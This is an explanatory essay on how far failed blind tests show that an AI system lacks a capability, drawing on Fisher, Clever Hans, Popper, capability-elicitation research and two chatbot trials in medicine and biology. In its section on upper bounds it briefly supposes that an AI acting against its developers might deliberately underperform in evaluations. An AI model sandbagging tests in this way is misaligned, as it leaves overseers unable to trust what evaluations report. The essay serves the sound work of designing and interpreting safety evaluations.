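# What null results in blind testing establish about claimed AI capabilities

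## Blind tests, null hypotheses and null results

A blind test is a test of a claimed ability in which somebody who could influence the outcome lacks information that could produce the expected result without that ability. Researchers use such tests on people, animals and machines. In artificial intelligence (AI), the claim may be about a system on its own, such as that a model can solve a certain kind of problem, or about its users, such as that a chatbot helps novices with laboratory work. Many of these tests end in a null result, meaning that the system does not do detectably better than chance, or that people with access to it do not do detectably better than people without. Whether a null result shows that the ability is absent depends on how the test works. Explanations of this usually start with an experiment involving eight cups of tea.

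### The tea-tasting experiment

The statistician Ronald Fisher described the experiment in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), and James Newman reprinted the chapter as Fisher's *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956). A lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares four cups each way and presents all eight in an order set by dice, cards or a table of random numbers. The lady knows there are four cups of each kind, but not which are which, and has to sort them into two groups of four.

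She can pick four of the eight cups in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 different sequences. Each group of four can be picked in 24 orders, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 distinct groups. Only one of them is correct. There are 4 × 4 = 16 groups with three correct cups and one wrong one, and so on down to the single group in which all four cups are wrong.

| Milk-first cups found | Ways, out of 70 | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
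|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/70 (1.4%) |
| 3 | 16 | 17/70 (24%) |
| 2 | 36 | 53/70 (76%) |
| 1 | 16 | 69/70 (99%) |
| 0 | 1 | 70/70 (100%) |

The null hypothesis is the statement that the test is designed to reject. Here it is that the order of pouring has no influence on the lady's judgments. The right-hand column gives the p-value of each result, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as good as the one observed. Better results have to be included because, as Fisher pointed out, a rare score is unimpressive if guessing often produces a better one. This would be true of three correct cups if guessing produced three in only one case out of 70 but four in 16 of the 70.

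The experimenter also fixes a significance level in advance and rejects the null hypothesis only if the p-value falls below it. Fisher used the customary 5%. At that level only a perfect sorting counts as a success, because mixing up one cup of each kind raises the p-value to 24%. An experiment with three cups of each kind would be useless at this level, because a guesser has a 1 in 20 chance of sorting them all correctly, so even a perfect sorting would not bring the p-value below 5%.

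A false positive (type I error) occurs when the lady is guessing and happens to sort all the cups correctly, which has a probability of 1/70. A false negative (type II error) occurs when she can taste a difference but makes a mistake and fails the test. A failed test only fails to show that she was right, so *The Lady tasting tea*, a university teaching page, goes too far when it describes this second error as concluding that she was lying.

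Fisher expected the lady to object to the strictness of the test. She might claim only that she is right more often than not. One remedy is to use more cups. With six of each kind, guessing gives a perfect sorting or a single exchange in 37 cases out of 924, or 4%, so that she can make one such mistake and still pass. Another is to toss a coin for each of the eight cups separately. Seven or more correct answers then have a probability of 9/256, or 3.5%, under guessing. Even so, a taster who is right about each cup three times out of four would fail this version about 63% of the time. (The probability that a test does detect an ability of a given size is its power.)

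Suppose that, in the version with the coin, the lady gets six cups out of eight right. The p-value is 37/256, or about 14%, so this is a null result. The 95% confidence interval contains every long-run rate of correct answers that a test at the 5% level would not reject, with 2.5% allowed in each direction. Intervals made this way include the true rate at least 95% of the time. Here the interval runs from about 35% to 97%. It includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing, but also 90%, which would take a strong ability to taste the difference. A report that said only "not significant" would leave out the second possibility.

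### Whether a null hypothesis can be accepted

Fisher held that an experiment can disprove the null hypothesis but can never prove or establish it. His argument depends partly on how exact a hypothesis is. "She is guessing" fixes the probability of every possible score, so the calculation is possible. If the hypothesis is "she has some ability", those probabilities can't be calculated until someone specifies how much. "She is never wrong" is also exact, and a single mistake would disprove it, but no finite number of correctly identified cups would prove it.

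Fisher defended this view in a 1935 letter to *Nature*, which *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests* (Inman, 1994) reprints with the rest of the exchange. A fisheries scientist, Hugo Buchanan-Wollaston, had complained that British researchers used one test to show both that a hypothesis was false and that its opposite was true, although over a large range of results neither conclusion was justified. Fisher agreed, writing that it was a logical fallacy, in statistics as elsewhere, to believe a hypothesis proved because the available facts do not contradict it. He added that only people who misunderstood significance tests committed "errors of the second kind", since a researcher who never accepts a null hypothesis cannot accept it wrongly.

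This was aimed at Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who had proposed a different approach two years before. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they looked for rules of behaviour, having given up hope of learning from a test whether a particular hypothesis is true. Such a rule tells the investigator to reject the hypothesis if some measure of the data passes a fixed limit and otherwise to accept it (or, they allowed, to remain in doubt). Its merit is that somebody who follows it will not be wrong too often in the long run. They treated the balance between the two kinds of error as a practical question, and compared it to the number of votes a court should require for a conviction, which depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals. Fisher had recommended their paper for publication in a 1932 referee's report, calling it a considerable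 advance.

"Accept" has a narrow meaning in this scheme. Neyman wrote in his 1950 textbook, quoted in Etz (2014), that accepting a hypothesis means only taking one action rather than another, without necessarily believing the hypothesis. A café owner following the rule might stop worrying about the order of pouring after the lady failed the test, but he would not have learned that she cannot taste the difference.

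Neyman could be more cautious than Fisher about accepting a null hypothesis. In *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, Neyman (1957) discussed an example from another of Fisher's books, on the ratio of black to red eyes in 33 families of the small crustacean *Gammarus*. The variation between families was only about half a standard error above the amount expected by chance. Fisher wrote that "effectively all the families agree", treating a null result as evidence that the families were the same. Neyman objected that a large p-value can easily occur when the hypothesis is badly wrong. Before accepting the hypothesis, he argued, one should ask how much harm a mistaken acceptance would do, and how probable such a large p-value would be if the families did differ to an important degree. If that probability is high, one should report that the experiment was too small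 or too poorly designed to settle the matter.

So neither school lets a failed test count as proof of absence, but Neyman's conditions are more useful to anyone who has to act on a null result. A company deciding whether to release an AI model after a test that found nothing needs to know how often the test would have missed a real danger, and Fisher's rule doesn't help with that. Bayesian Spectacles' *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You* repeats a deeper objection from the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, that data can count against the null hypothesis in Fisher's procedure but never in its favour.

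### Clever Hans and the kinds of blinding

All of these calculations assume that a taster without the ability could only guess. Fisher showed how easily that assumption fails. If every milk-first cup also contained sugar and no other cup did, the lady could separate the two groups by sweetness, and her chance of labelling them correctly would be 35 in 70 instead of 1 in 70. The test would be worthless even though nobody had told her which cups were which. Random order prevents accidental differences between the cups from favouring one answer, but it cannot remove an extra difference that the experimenter introduces between the two groups.

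The best-known case of such a second route is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin at the beginning of the twentieth century whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to answer questions by tapping with his hoof. Hans appeared to read, count, add and know the calendar. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that each man knew only his own. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, gives these results:

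| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody present knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst then fitted large blinders to the horse's head. Hans answered correctly in 2 of 35 trials (6%) when he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of 56 trials when he could. Popular accounts often confuse the two experiments. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for example, gives 6% as the score when von Osten did not know the answer, rather than when Hans could not see the questioner. Questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly after posing a problem and jerked their heads up a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped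 tapping when he saw the jerk.

Several people can pass information into a result, so "blind" is vague unless one says who was blind to what. The subject is the one whose performance or behaviour is being tested. The lady did not know which cups had the milk first, so she could sort them only by taste. When Pfungst's colleagues timed the head movements of von Osten and Carl Schillings, another regular questioner, the two men were the subjects. They believed the stopwatches were there to measure the horse's speed. If they had known the real purpose, they might have held still or moved more.

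The assessor asks the questions, or observes and scores the answers. An assessor who knows the right answer can give it away, as von Osten did, and can also see what he expects to see. In the timing experiment, Pfungst guarded against such expectations by having the questioner keep the chosen number to himself until the trial was over, so that the observers could not anticipate the last tap. Blinding of assessors also fails easily. In a series that was supposed to be blind, Hans named the right weekday for 4 dates out of 14, but it emerged that his keeper was standing by and knew those four days. Both Hans and the keeper failed on more remote dates.

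The analyst decides which trials count and how to group them. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, Pfungst could not always tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Of 108 trials, he classed 25 as "not seen" (24% correct), 44 as "seen" (82%) and 39 as "undecided" (72%). Von Osten counted the undecided trials as ones in which the horse saw nothing. Counted that way, Hans was right in about 34 of 64 trials without sight of the questioner, or 53%, and appeared not to need visual signals. An analyst who must classify doubtful trials before learning which answers were correct cannot shift the total in the direction he prefers.

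The subject of an AI test may be the model itself or a group of volunteers who attempt a task with or without the model's help. Volunteers usually know whether they are using a chatbot, and little can be done about that, but the people who mark their work don't have to know.

### What blinding does to a success and to a failure

When the questioner knew the answers, Hans could have scored 98% either by reading numerals or by picking up a signal. If he had scored as well when nobody present knew the number, a signal could not have explained it. Blinding makes a success more credible because it rules out other explanations.

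A failure is harder to interpret. A horse may do badly in a blind trial because he cannot read, but also because he is tired, frightened or confused by an unfamiliar procedure. Pfungst was aware of this, and he did not regard the negative results that others had obtained with Hans in single trials as objectively valid. He therefore alternated blind trials with trials in which the questioner knew the answer. When Hans failed to tap an 8 that nobody knew, someone who did know it asked for the same number again, and Hans tapped it. This comparison made the failures informative, whereas blinding alone would have left the other explanations open.

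According to Skeptoid, a podcast on popular misconceptions, von Osten explained the failures by arguing that Hans noticed when a questioner did not know the answer, lost respect for him and refused to cooperate. The trials with blinders are good evidence against this, since the questioner knew the number he had asked for and Hans still failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst could also make Hans stop at any number by moving his own head. His conclusion that the horse could neither read nor count rests on all of this evidence, and would have been much weaker if it had rested on the 8% alone.

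Fisher made a related point about the tea. If some cups contain Indian tea and others Chinese, the test remains valid as long as the order is random, in the sense that a guesser still has only a 1 in 70 chance of passing. But the difference between the leaves may mask the smaller difference being tested, and a lady with a real ability would then have little chance of showing it. Her failure would be almost no evidence that she lacked the ability, even though the test was properly blind.

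How much this matters depends on the claim. A capability claim is that a system can do a stated task, at a stated rate and under stated conditions, as the lady claimed of herself and von Osten of his horse. If a blind test of such a claim finds nothing, the claim lacks that support, and whoever made it can try again with a better test. An absence claim is that a capability or a harmful behaviour does not occur, or occurs less often than some stated rate. A developer makes one by saying that its model cannot help an amateur make a weapon, or does not produce a certain kind of harmful answer. The null result is then the evidence for the claim, but a flawed test, such as one with a tired horse or badly mixed teas, would produce the same result. The strictest absence claim, "this never happens", is like "she is never wrong" in that one counterexample refutes it and no finite series of clean trials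 can prove it.

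## What a failed test refutes

### Claims that a single case can settle

The difference between refuting "this never happens" and proving it is central to the philosopher Karl Popper's work. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he held that passing a test supports a theory only temporarily, because a later test may overthrow it, but that a false prediction shows the theory it was deduced from to be false.

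Popper traced this to the form of the statements. A universal statement, such as "all ravens are black", covers an unlimited number of cases. One white raven refutes it, but nobody can verify it by inspecting every raven that has ever lived or will live. Finding a white raven verifies an existential statement, such as "there are white ravens", but no failed search refutes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* similarly notes that failing to see a unicorn in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

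The claim "Some prompt makes this system write working malware" is existential, so a single success proves it. A hundred failed prompts don't refute it, because the next one may still work. For the same reason, they don't prove its negation, the universal claim that no prompt makes the system write working malware.

Most language models have a finite number of possible prompts, because they read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and accept only a limited number of them at once. Popper allowed that a claim about a finite set, such as "nobody now alive is taller than eight feet", could be settled by checking every member. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different prompts of only ten tokens each, which is too many to check. A tester can settle only a claim about a short list, for example that a model gives no harmful answer to any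 of 500 particular prompts when random variation in its output is switched off. That result doesn't establish whether the model would give a harmful answer to any other prompt.

The claim that a system can succeed at least once is also too easy to satisfy. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct mathematical proof. If "can" meant only that success is possible, this program could do almost anything that can be done in writing. Most people who ask what a system can do want to know how reliably it succeeds.

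### Stating a claim so that a test can count against it

Popper described how a claim of existence became testable in chemistry. Chemists searched in vain for element 72 until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. As long as the claim was only that the element existed somewhere, a failed search did not count against it. Once Bohr had predicted its properties, a failure to find it where the theory implied would have counted against the theory.

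A claim about an AI system can be refuted if it specifies the task, the success rate and the conditions, which serve the same purpose as Bohr's predictions. No number of failures would refute the claim "This model can fix software bugs." Suppose the developer claims instead that the model fixes at least 70% of the bugs in a certain collection, given the code and one attempt at each, without human help. A tester draws 20 bugs at random and the model fixes eight. A model with a 70% success rate would fix eight or fewer in only about one such test in 200, so the result counts heavily against the claim.

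| Claim | Effect of one instance of X | Effect of many trials without X |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompt makes the system do X | Verifies it | Does not refute it |
| The system never does X | Refutes it | Does not prove it |
| The system does X in at least 70% of trials of a stated kind | Settles nothing | Counts heavily against it |

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities from one model to another, formally defines what it means for a model to have a capability. Let m(q, p) be the model's score on question q with prompt format p. The model has the capability if the average of m(q, p) over stated distributions of questions and prompts is significantly above a baseline τ, and remains so when the wording changes slightly. Changing either distribution or τ changes the claim, so an earlier failure may not bear on the new one.

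An average score of 50% may come from a model that always solves half of the tasks and never the rest, or from one that solves each task in half of its attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore defines capability task by task, within a fixed computing budget. A task is out of reach if the model's chance of success is practically zero, reliably solvable if the chance is above a chosen threshold, and unstable if it is in between. Claims about unstable tasks have to state the number of attempts, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will usually fail if it gets one attempt, but has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

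### The argument from failure

Somebody who concludes from a failed test that a capability is absent is arguing as follows:

1. If the system had the capability at level L, it would succeed in this test at rate r or more.
2. It did not succeed at that rate.
3. So it lacks the capability at level L.

The argument is valid, so the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Premise 2 rests on a sample, so it can be wrong by chance. Premise 1 is harder to defend because the test does not provide evidence for it.

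In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work and that nothing is disturbing them. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Popper likewise wrote that scientists deduce predictions "with the help of other statements, previously accepted".

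In a test of an AI system, the auxiliary assumptions include that the question is clear and that the scoring program recognises a correct answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed item as evidence of a missing capability, since the cause may be ambiguous wording, an accident in generating the text or a fault in extracting the answer from it. The paper recommends looking at groups of similar items. This makes accidents less likely to mislead, but it doesn't help when a fault affects the whole group. If the scoring program accepts only numerals such as "57" and the model always writes numbers as words, the model will fail every item in the group even if its answers are correct.

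A model can also fail because the task requires more than the capability in question, though testers often assume it doesn't. To judge which of two cars in a photograph is closer, for example, a model first has to find the cars. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, distinguishes "natural capability", the success rate when the model receives only the task, from "intrinsic capability", the success rate when the tester also supplies correct answers to the preliminary steps. If a model can judge which car is closer only after being told where the cars are, its earlier failure is evidence about its ability to find cars. The method can separate out only the preliminary steps that the tester has thought of.

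Duhem's point gives anyone who dislikes a result a way to reject it. Popper accepted that no theory can be conclusively disproved, because its defenders can always call the experiment unreliable, as some defenders of Newton did against Einstein. He therefore proposed a rule that scientists should not adopt procedures that protect a statement from falsification. A developer breaks this rule if he blames the prompt for every failure but never names a prompt that would work. He has then gone back to claiming that some working prompt exists. It is more reasonable to object that the scoring program rejected correct answers, since anyone can check this by reading the answers.

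### Competence, performance and attempts

Premise 1 also assumes that a system with a capability will display it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what someone can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. A language model's performance similarly depends on what they call background conditions, such as the form of the prompt and the method of choosing each word from the probabilities the model assigns. Changing these conditions can change the score greatly without changing the model.

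One could therefore say that a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin say that practitioners use this definition, but object that it counts coincidental successes. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer is correct although the model has not added anything. Similarly, Kevin might have memorised which vases were forgeries.

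Their own proposal, the conditional analysis, adds a requirement. A model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task when its output is best explained as being directed at that task. They call producing such output "trying", without assuming that the model has intentions. To check for it, a tester makes some changes to the question that should affect the answer and some that should not. If the question is "What is 23 + 34?", a model that is adding will change its answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model instructed to output 57 gives the same answer to 24 + 34, so its output does not count as an attempt at addition. The tester discards such outputs, along with refusals, before calculating the success rate.

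Refusals can change what a null result means. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 requests correctly. If it attempted all 100, it succeeded in 10% of its attempts. If it refused 88, it succeeded in 83% of its 12 attempts. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model on human preferences mostly affects how often it tries to do harmful things and leaves the ability intact. If they are right, a high refusal rate is evidence of how the model behaves with those prompts, but very little evidence of what it could do. They add that success rates are less trustworthy when the model rarely tries, so the 83% would need confirmation from more than 12 attempts.

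The check does not suit every task. In translation, almost any change to a sentence also changes the correct answer, so a tester may not find a change that should leave the answer the same. A model might also be trained so thoroughly that no prompt ever makes it try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, even though most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this and suggest a possible amendment, which would require the model to have some action practically available to it that would lead to success.

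The phrase "some background conditions" causes a bigger difficulty for null results. In Harding and Sharadin's protocol, the evaluator tries several sets of conditions and concludes that the model lacks the capability if "there is no such set" in which it reliably succeeds. If this means no set that the evaluator tried, the conclusion does not follow, since another set might work. If it means no set at all, no finite evaluation can establish it. Popper's asymmetry applies here because their definition of a capability contains an existential claim.

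The problem is easier to handle if the claim is about a particular use. Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities that are specific to a deployment, where the evaluator varies only what users could vary, which for a commercial chatbot is usually the prompt. They also consider a model behind a filter that stops every harmful output before the user sees it. The product cannot produce such outputs, but the model inside it still can. A failed attempt to get harmful text out of the product would support the claim that the product lacks this ability, but would be no evidence about what a thief could do with a copy of the model.

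### Easy tests and hard tests

The plausibility of premise 1 depends heavily on the difficulty of the test. Suppose the claimed capability is keeping the accounts of a small company. A system that could do this would almost certainly be able to add up a column of figures, so if it repeatedly fails to do so under fair conditions, it very probably cannot keep the accounts. But a system that can keep the accounts might well be unable to untangle the books of a bank that had hidden its losses, so failing at that is compatible with the capability. If a capable system fails the easy test 5% of the time and the hard test 80% of the time, failure on the hard test is to be expected even from a capable system.

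Failing an easy test is stronger evidence that a capability is absent than failing a hard one, and the reverse is true of passing. Anyone who hopes to show that a capability is absent should therefore choose the easiest task that the capability requires. For example, a model that cannot answer written questions about basic laboratory technique is unlikely to be good at guiding an amateur through the construction of a virus. If it answers them all, it may or may not be a good guide, so its developer needs a harder test. As models improve, they pass the easy tests and developers have to rely on harder ones. Failing these is weaker evidence of absence, because a model could fail them and still be dangerous.

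"Easy" here must mean easy for any system that has the capability, which is different from easy for people. A person who cannot add is unlikely to be a good bookkeeper, but a language model that adds badly may use a calculator program and keep excellent accounts. Its failure at unaided addition would count against its bookkeeping ability only if it had no calculator or other way to get the sums right.

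### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argue from difficulties of this kind that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a system can do but not upper bounds (*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, 2024). A system that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might succeed after further training or with better tools, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of it.

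The main example comes from computer security. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory-handling error. When another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model different tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The 5% result was therefore far from an upper bound on the model's ability.

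Barnett and Thiergart state their thesis in stronger and weaker ways. The weakest version is that failing to find a capability does not mean it isn't there. Popper's asymmetry is enough to support this. They also write that such a failure "does not on its own provide strong evidence" of absence. This is also right, because the failure is informative only in combination with premise 1, which needs evidence from elsewhere.

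The argument does not support the strongest version of its conclusion, which is that evaluations do not provide strong evidence of absence and that more thorough evaluation cannot overcome this within the current paradigm. Evaluators can collect evidence for premise 1 by showing that the same test detects the capability in a system known to have it, and by choosing an easy task that the capability requires. If a model still could not add two-digit numbers after hundreds of differently worded prompts, worked examples and some extra training, that would be strong evidence, though not proof, that it could not keep accounts without a calculator.

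Barnett and Thiergart themselves make an exception for misuse by people. An evaluator who wants to know what criminals could do with a model only has to be better than they are at drawing out its capabilities, and does not need to discover everything it can do. Evaluators may have an advantage here, for example if they have access to a version without safety training. They are probably better at this than amateurs, but perhaps not better than a hostile state, and most of their advantage disappears if the model is published or stolen. Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations fall well short of this standard. If one did meet it, the result would be an upper bound on what a certain group of people could do with the model under certain conditions.

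No such comparison is available for a system that acts on its own against its developers' wishes. It might use abilities that no evaluator had discovered, or deliberately perform badly in the test. Their pessimism about upper bounds is most convincing in this case.

Lower bounds also depend on assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart write that success "conclusively establishes" a capability, but a model may succeed because it has memorised the answers or, like the one told to output 57, because of something else in the prompt. Evaluators can often rule out these explanations with new questions and proper blinding. A failure is harder to interpret because a method that nobody has tried might still succeed.

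### The Oxford study of medical advice

A randomised study from Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested how well members of the public did with chatbots and how well the chatbots did alone. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article, more than 1,200 British participants took part, most of them without medical training. Each received a written medical scenario. Some discussed it with a commercial chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Llama, while a control group used the sources they would normally use at home, mainly Google.

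Participants with chatbots identified the correct condition about 34% of the time, and less than half the time they chose the course of action that a panel of doctors had judged right. CNA reports that they did no better than the control group. The chatbots gave the correct diagnosis 94% of the time when the researchers typed in the full scenarios.

Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an essay by one of the researchers, reports a less favourable result for diagnosis, with chatbot users less likely than the control group to identify the condition. That would be more than a null result, because the test would have detected worse performance with chatbots. The two accounts agree that chatbots did not help people decide where to seek care.

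Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can do something from the claim that a user can do it with the model. The comparison between the two groups counts against a claim of the second kind, that untrained people make better medical decisions with these chatbots than with their usual sources. It does not count against the claim that the models can name a condition from a complete written description, which the 94% supports. A researcher who had seen only one of these figures might have concluded from the 34% that the models knew little medicine, or expected from the 94% that the public would benefit.

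In the conversations, about half of the mistakes seemed to be due to users. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but left out their location and frequency, and the chatbot suggested indigestion when the answer was gallstones. In other cases the chatbot named the right condition, but the participant didn't notice or remember it. Typing in the whole scenario removed both problems, because the model received all the facts and nobody had to pick the diagnosis out of a conversation.

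Whether these failures count against the models depends on what the task includes. Two participants started from the same symptoms, a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but described them slightly differently. One was told the problem was minor, and the other was told to go to the emergency room. Andrew Bean, the paper's lead author, questioned whether users should be responsible for knowing which symptoms to mention, and said that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. If giving medical advice includes finding out what the patient has left out, the test that produced the 94% skipped part of the task, and the poor results with real users are evidence about the models.

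The chatbot group's failure to improve on the question of where to seek care is harder to blame on communication, because the models' own judgement may also have been poor. CNA reports that the chatbots struggled to tell urgent cases from non-urgent ones even when they had the full scenario, although the essay in Business Standard says that they often suggested an appropriate level of care.

The study also rests on auxiliary assumptions. Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own illness than about an invented one. The control group could search the internet, so the result does not show that a chatbot is no better than having no help. OpenAI replied that it had phased out the model in the study and that its current models were significantly better at health questions, citing internal data. In response to this kind of objection,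 according to the essay, studies of newer chatbots used to judge how urgently patients need care suggest that the same problems remain.

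## How likely the test was to detect the capability

A capable system may fail a test through bad luck, even if the questions are clear, the scoring is accurate and the system is trying. The power of a test is its probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when an effect of a stated size is present. At 90% power, one capable system in ten fails; at 30%, seven in ten do. The same test has high power for large effects and low power for small ones, so "the study had 80% power" means little unless the effect size is also given.

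### What power depends on

Suppose a system must pick the real photograph from each of 20 pairs of images. A guesser has a 5.8% chance of getting 14 or more right and a 2.1% chance of getting 15 or more, so the system needs 15 to beat chance at the 5% level. A system that is right 70% of the time averages only 14 and reaches 15 about 42% of the time, so this test is more likely to miss the ability than to detect it. With 50 pairs, the system needs 32 correct answers to pass. The same system averages 35 and passes about 86% of the time.

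| True rate of correct answers | 20 trials (15 needed) | 50 trials (32 needed) | 100 trials (59 needed) | 200 trials (113 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 60% | 13% | 34% | 62% | 86% |
| 70% | 42% | 86% | 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Power rises with the size of the effect and the number of trials. A system that is right 70% of the time has an 86% chance of passing with 50 trials, but one that is right 60% of the time needs 200 trials to be as likely to pass. Its accuracy is half as far above chance, and it needs four times as many trials because the random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. The trials also have to be independent. Asking a model about the same pair 50 times shows how consistently it answers that question, but very little about its accuracy on other pairs.

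With the same number of trials, a stricter significance level reduces false positives but increases false negatives. At the 1% level, the passing score for 20 trials rises to 16, and the 70% system's chance of passing falls from 42% to 24%.

Power also depends on noise, which is variation unrelated to the effect. Suppose volunteers with a chatbot score one point higher, out of ten, than volunteers without one. If the standard deviation within each group is two points, researchers need about 64 people per group for 80% power at the usual two-sided 5% significance level. If it is one point, they need about 17 per group. Researchers can reduce noise by recruiting similar people or marking the work more consistently, although a study of very similar people provides weaker evidence about everyone else.

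The smallest detectable effect is the smallest one for which a test reaches a chosen power, usually 80%. For the photograph test, it is a success rate of about 80% with 20 trials, 69% with 50 and 59% with 200. If a developer claims that a system is right 65% of the time, a null result in 20 trials is very weak evidence against the claim, because a system that good would fail the test about three times out of four.

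The customary standard of 80% power and a 5% significance level is based on the view that a false positive is worse than a false negative. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that the reverse is true in studies of harmful uplift, where uplift is the improvement in people's performance caused by access to an AI system. In their view, overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm. They ask researchers to choose the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement, and to recruit enough people for at least 95% power to detect it.

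### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of whether chatbots help novices with practical laboratory work, a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that were harmless stand-ins for the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off.

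Participants knew which group they were in, but the investigators, analysts and assessors did not. Participants handed in samples under secret codes to two couriers who had no part in the assessment, and staff mixed samples from both groups before testing them. The team lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended because the original mark was too high for the materials provided, but it did so before learning who had been in which group.

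The primary outcome, which the team had named in advance as the main test, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The team used Fisher's exact test, which is the tea-tasting calculation applied to two groups of people. If chatbots made no difference, at least four of the nine successful participants would land in the chatbot group by chance 75.9% of the time. That probability is the p-value, and it means the result is far from statistically significant.

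### Why the trial had less power than planned

The researchers chose the sample size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to finish. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Experts and experienced forecasters who answered a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%, which were also far above the actual rates.

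Hong and colleagues recalculated the power using the internet group's actual completion rate and expressed the possible effects as odds ratios. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the odds ratio here is the chatbot group's odds divided by the internet group's. If 6.6% of the internet group finish, an odds ratio of 2 means that about 12% of the chatbot group do, and the trial had roughly 36% power to detect that effect. An odds ratio of 3 means that about 17% do, and the power was roughly 73%. The planners had assumed completion rates that correspond to an odds ratio of about 2.9, so even if the effect had been that large, the trial would have had about a one in four chance of missing it.

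The trial had low statistical power because successes were rare. With five completions in the internet group, the chatbot group would have needed 13 for a significant result, and a difference of a few completions can easily arise by chance. A new trial would need roughly 440 people in each group to detect an odds ratio of 2 with 90% power. A member of the trial team wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the existing trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. The team member added that most of the costs are fixed, and that finding people able to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

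### Which effects the trial excludes

The result is still informative despite the test's low power. The risk ratio (the chatbot group's completion rate divided by the internet group's) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. An interval for the difference in completion rates, calculated from the same counts by a standard method, runs from about ten percentage points worse with chatbots to seven points better.

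| Possible effect of chatbots on completing the core tasks | Excluded at the 95% level? |
|---|---|
| The planned improvement of 21.6 percentage points | Yes |
| The forecast improvement of 15 points | Yes |
| An improvement of 5 points | No |
| Five times as many people finish | Yes |
| 2.15 times as many finish, the planned ratio | No |
| No difference | No |
| Half as many finish | No |

The data exclude the planned difference but not the planned ratio because hardly anyone finished. The planned difference was large partly because the planners expected many people to finish even without chatbots. When completion rates are very low, a ratio of more than two adds only a few percentage points. For example, the upper limit of 2.62 would fit true completion rates of around 3% and 8.5%.

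A reader worried about misuse has to decide whether the difference between the success rates or their ratio matters more. If a thousand novices attempted something dangerous, seven more successes per hundred would mean 70 more in total, which is a lot. But the trial gave its participants a working laboratory, materials and well-defined goals, which real attackers would have to find for themselves. Attackers would probably succeed less often, so the ratio may apply to them better than the difference does.

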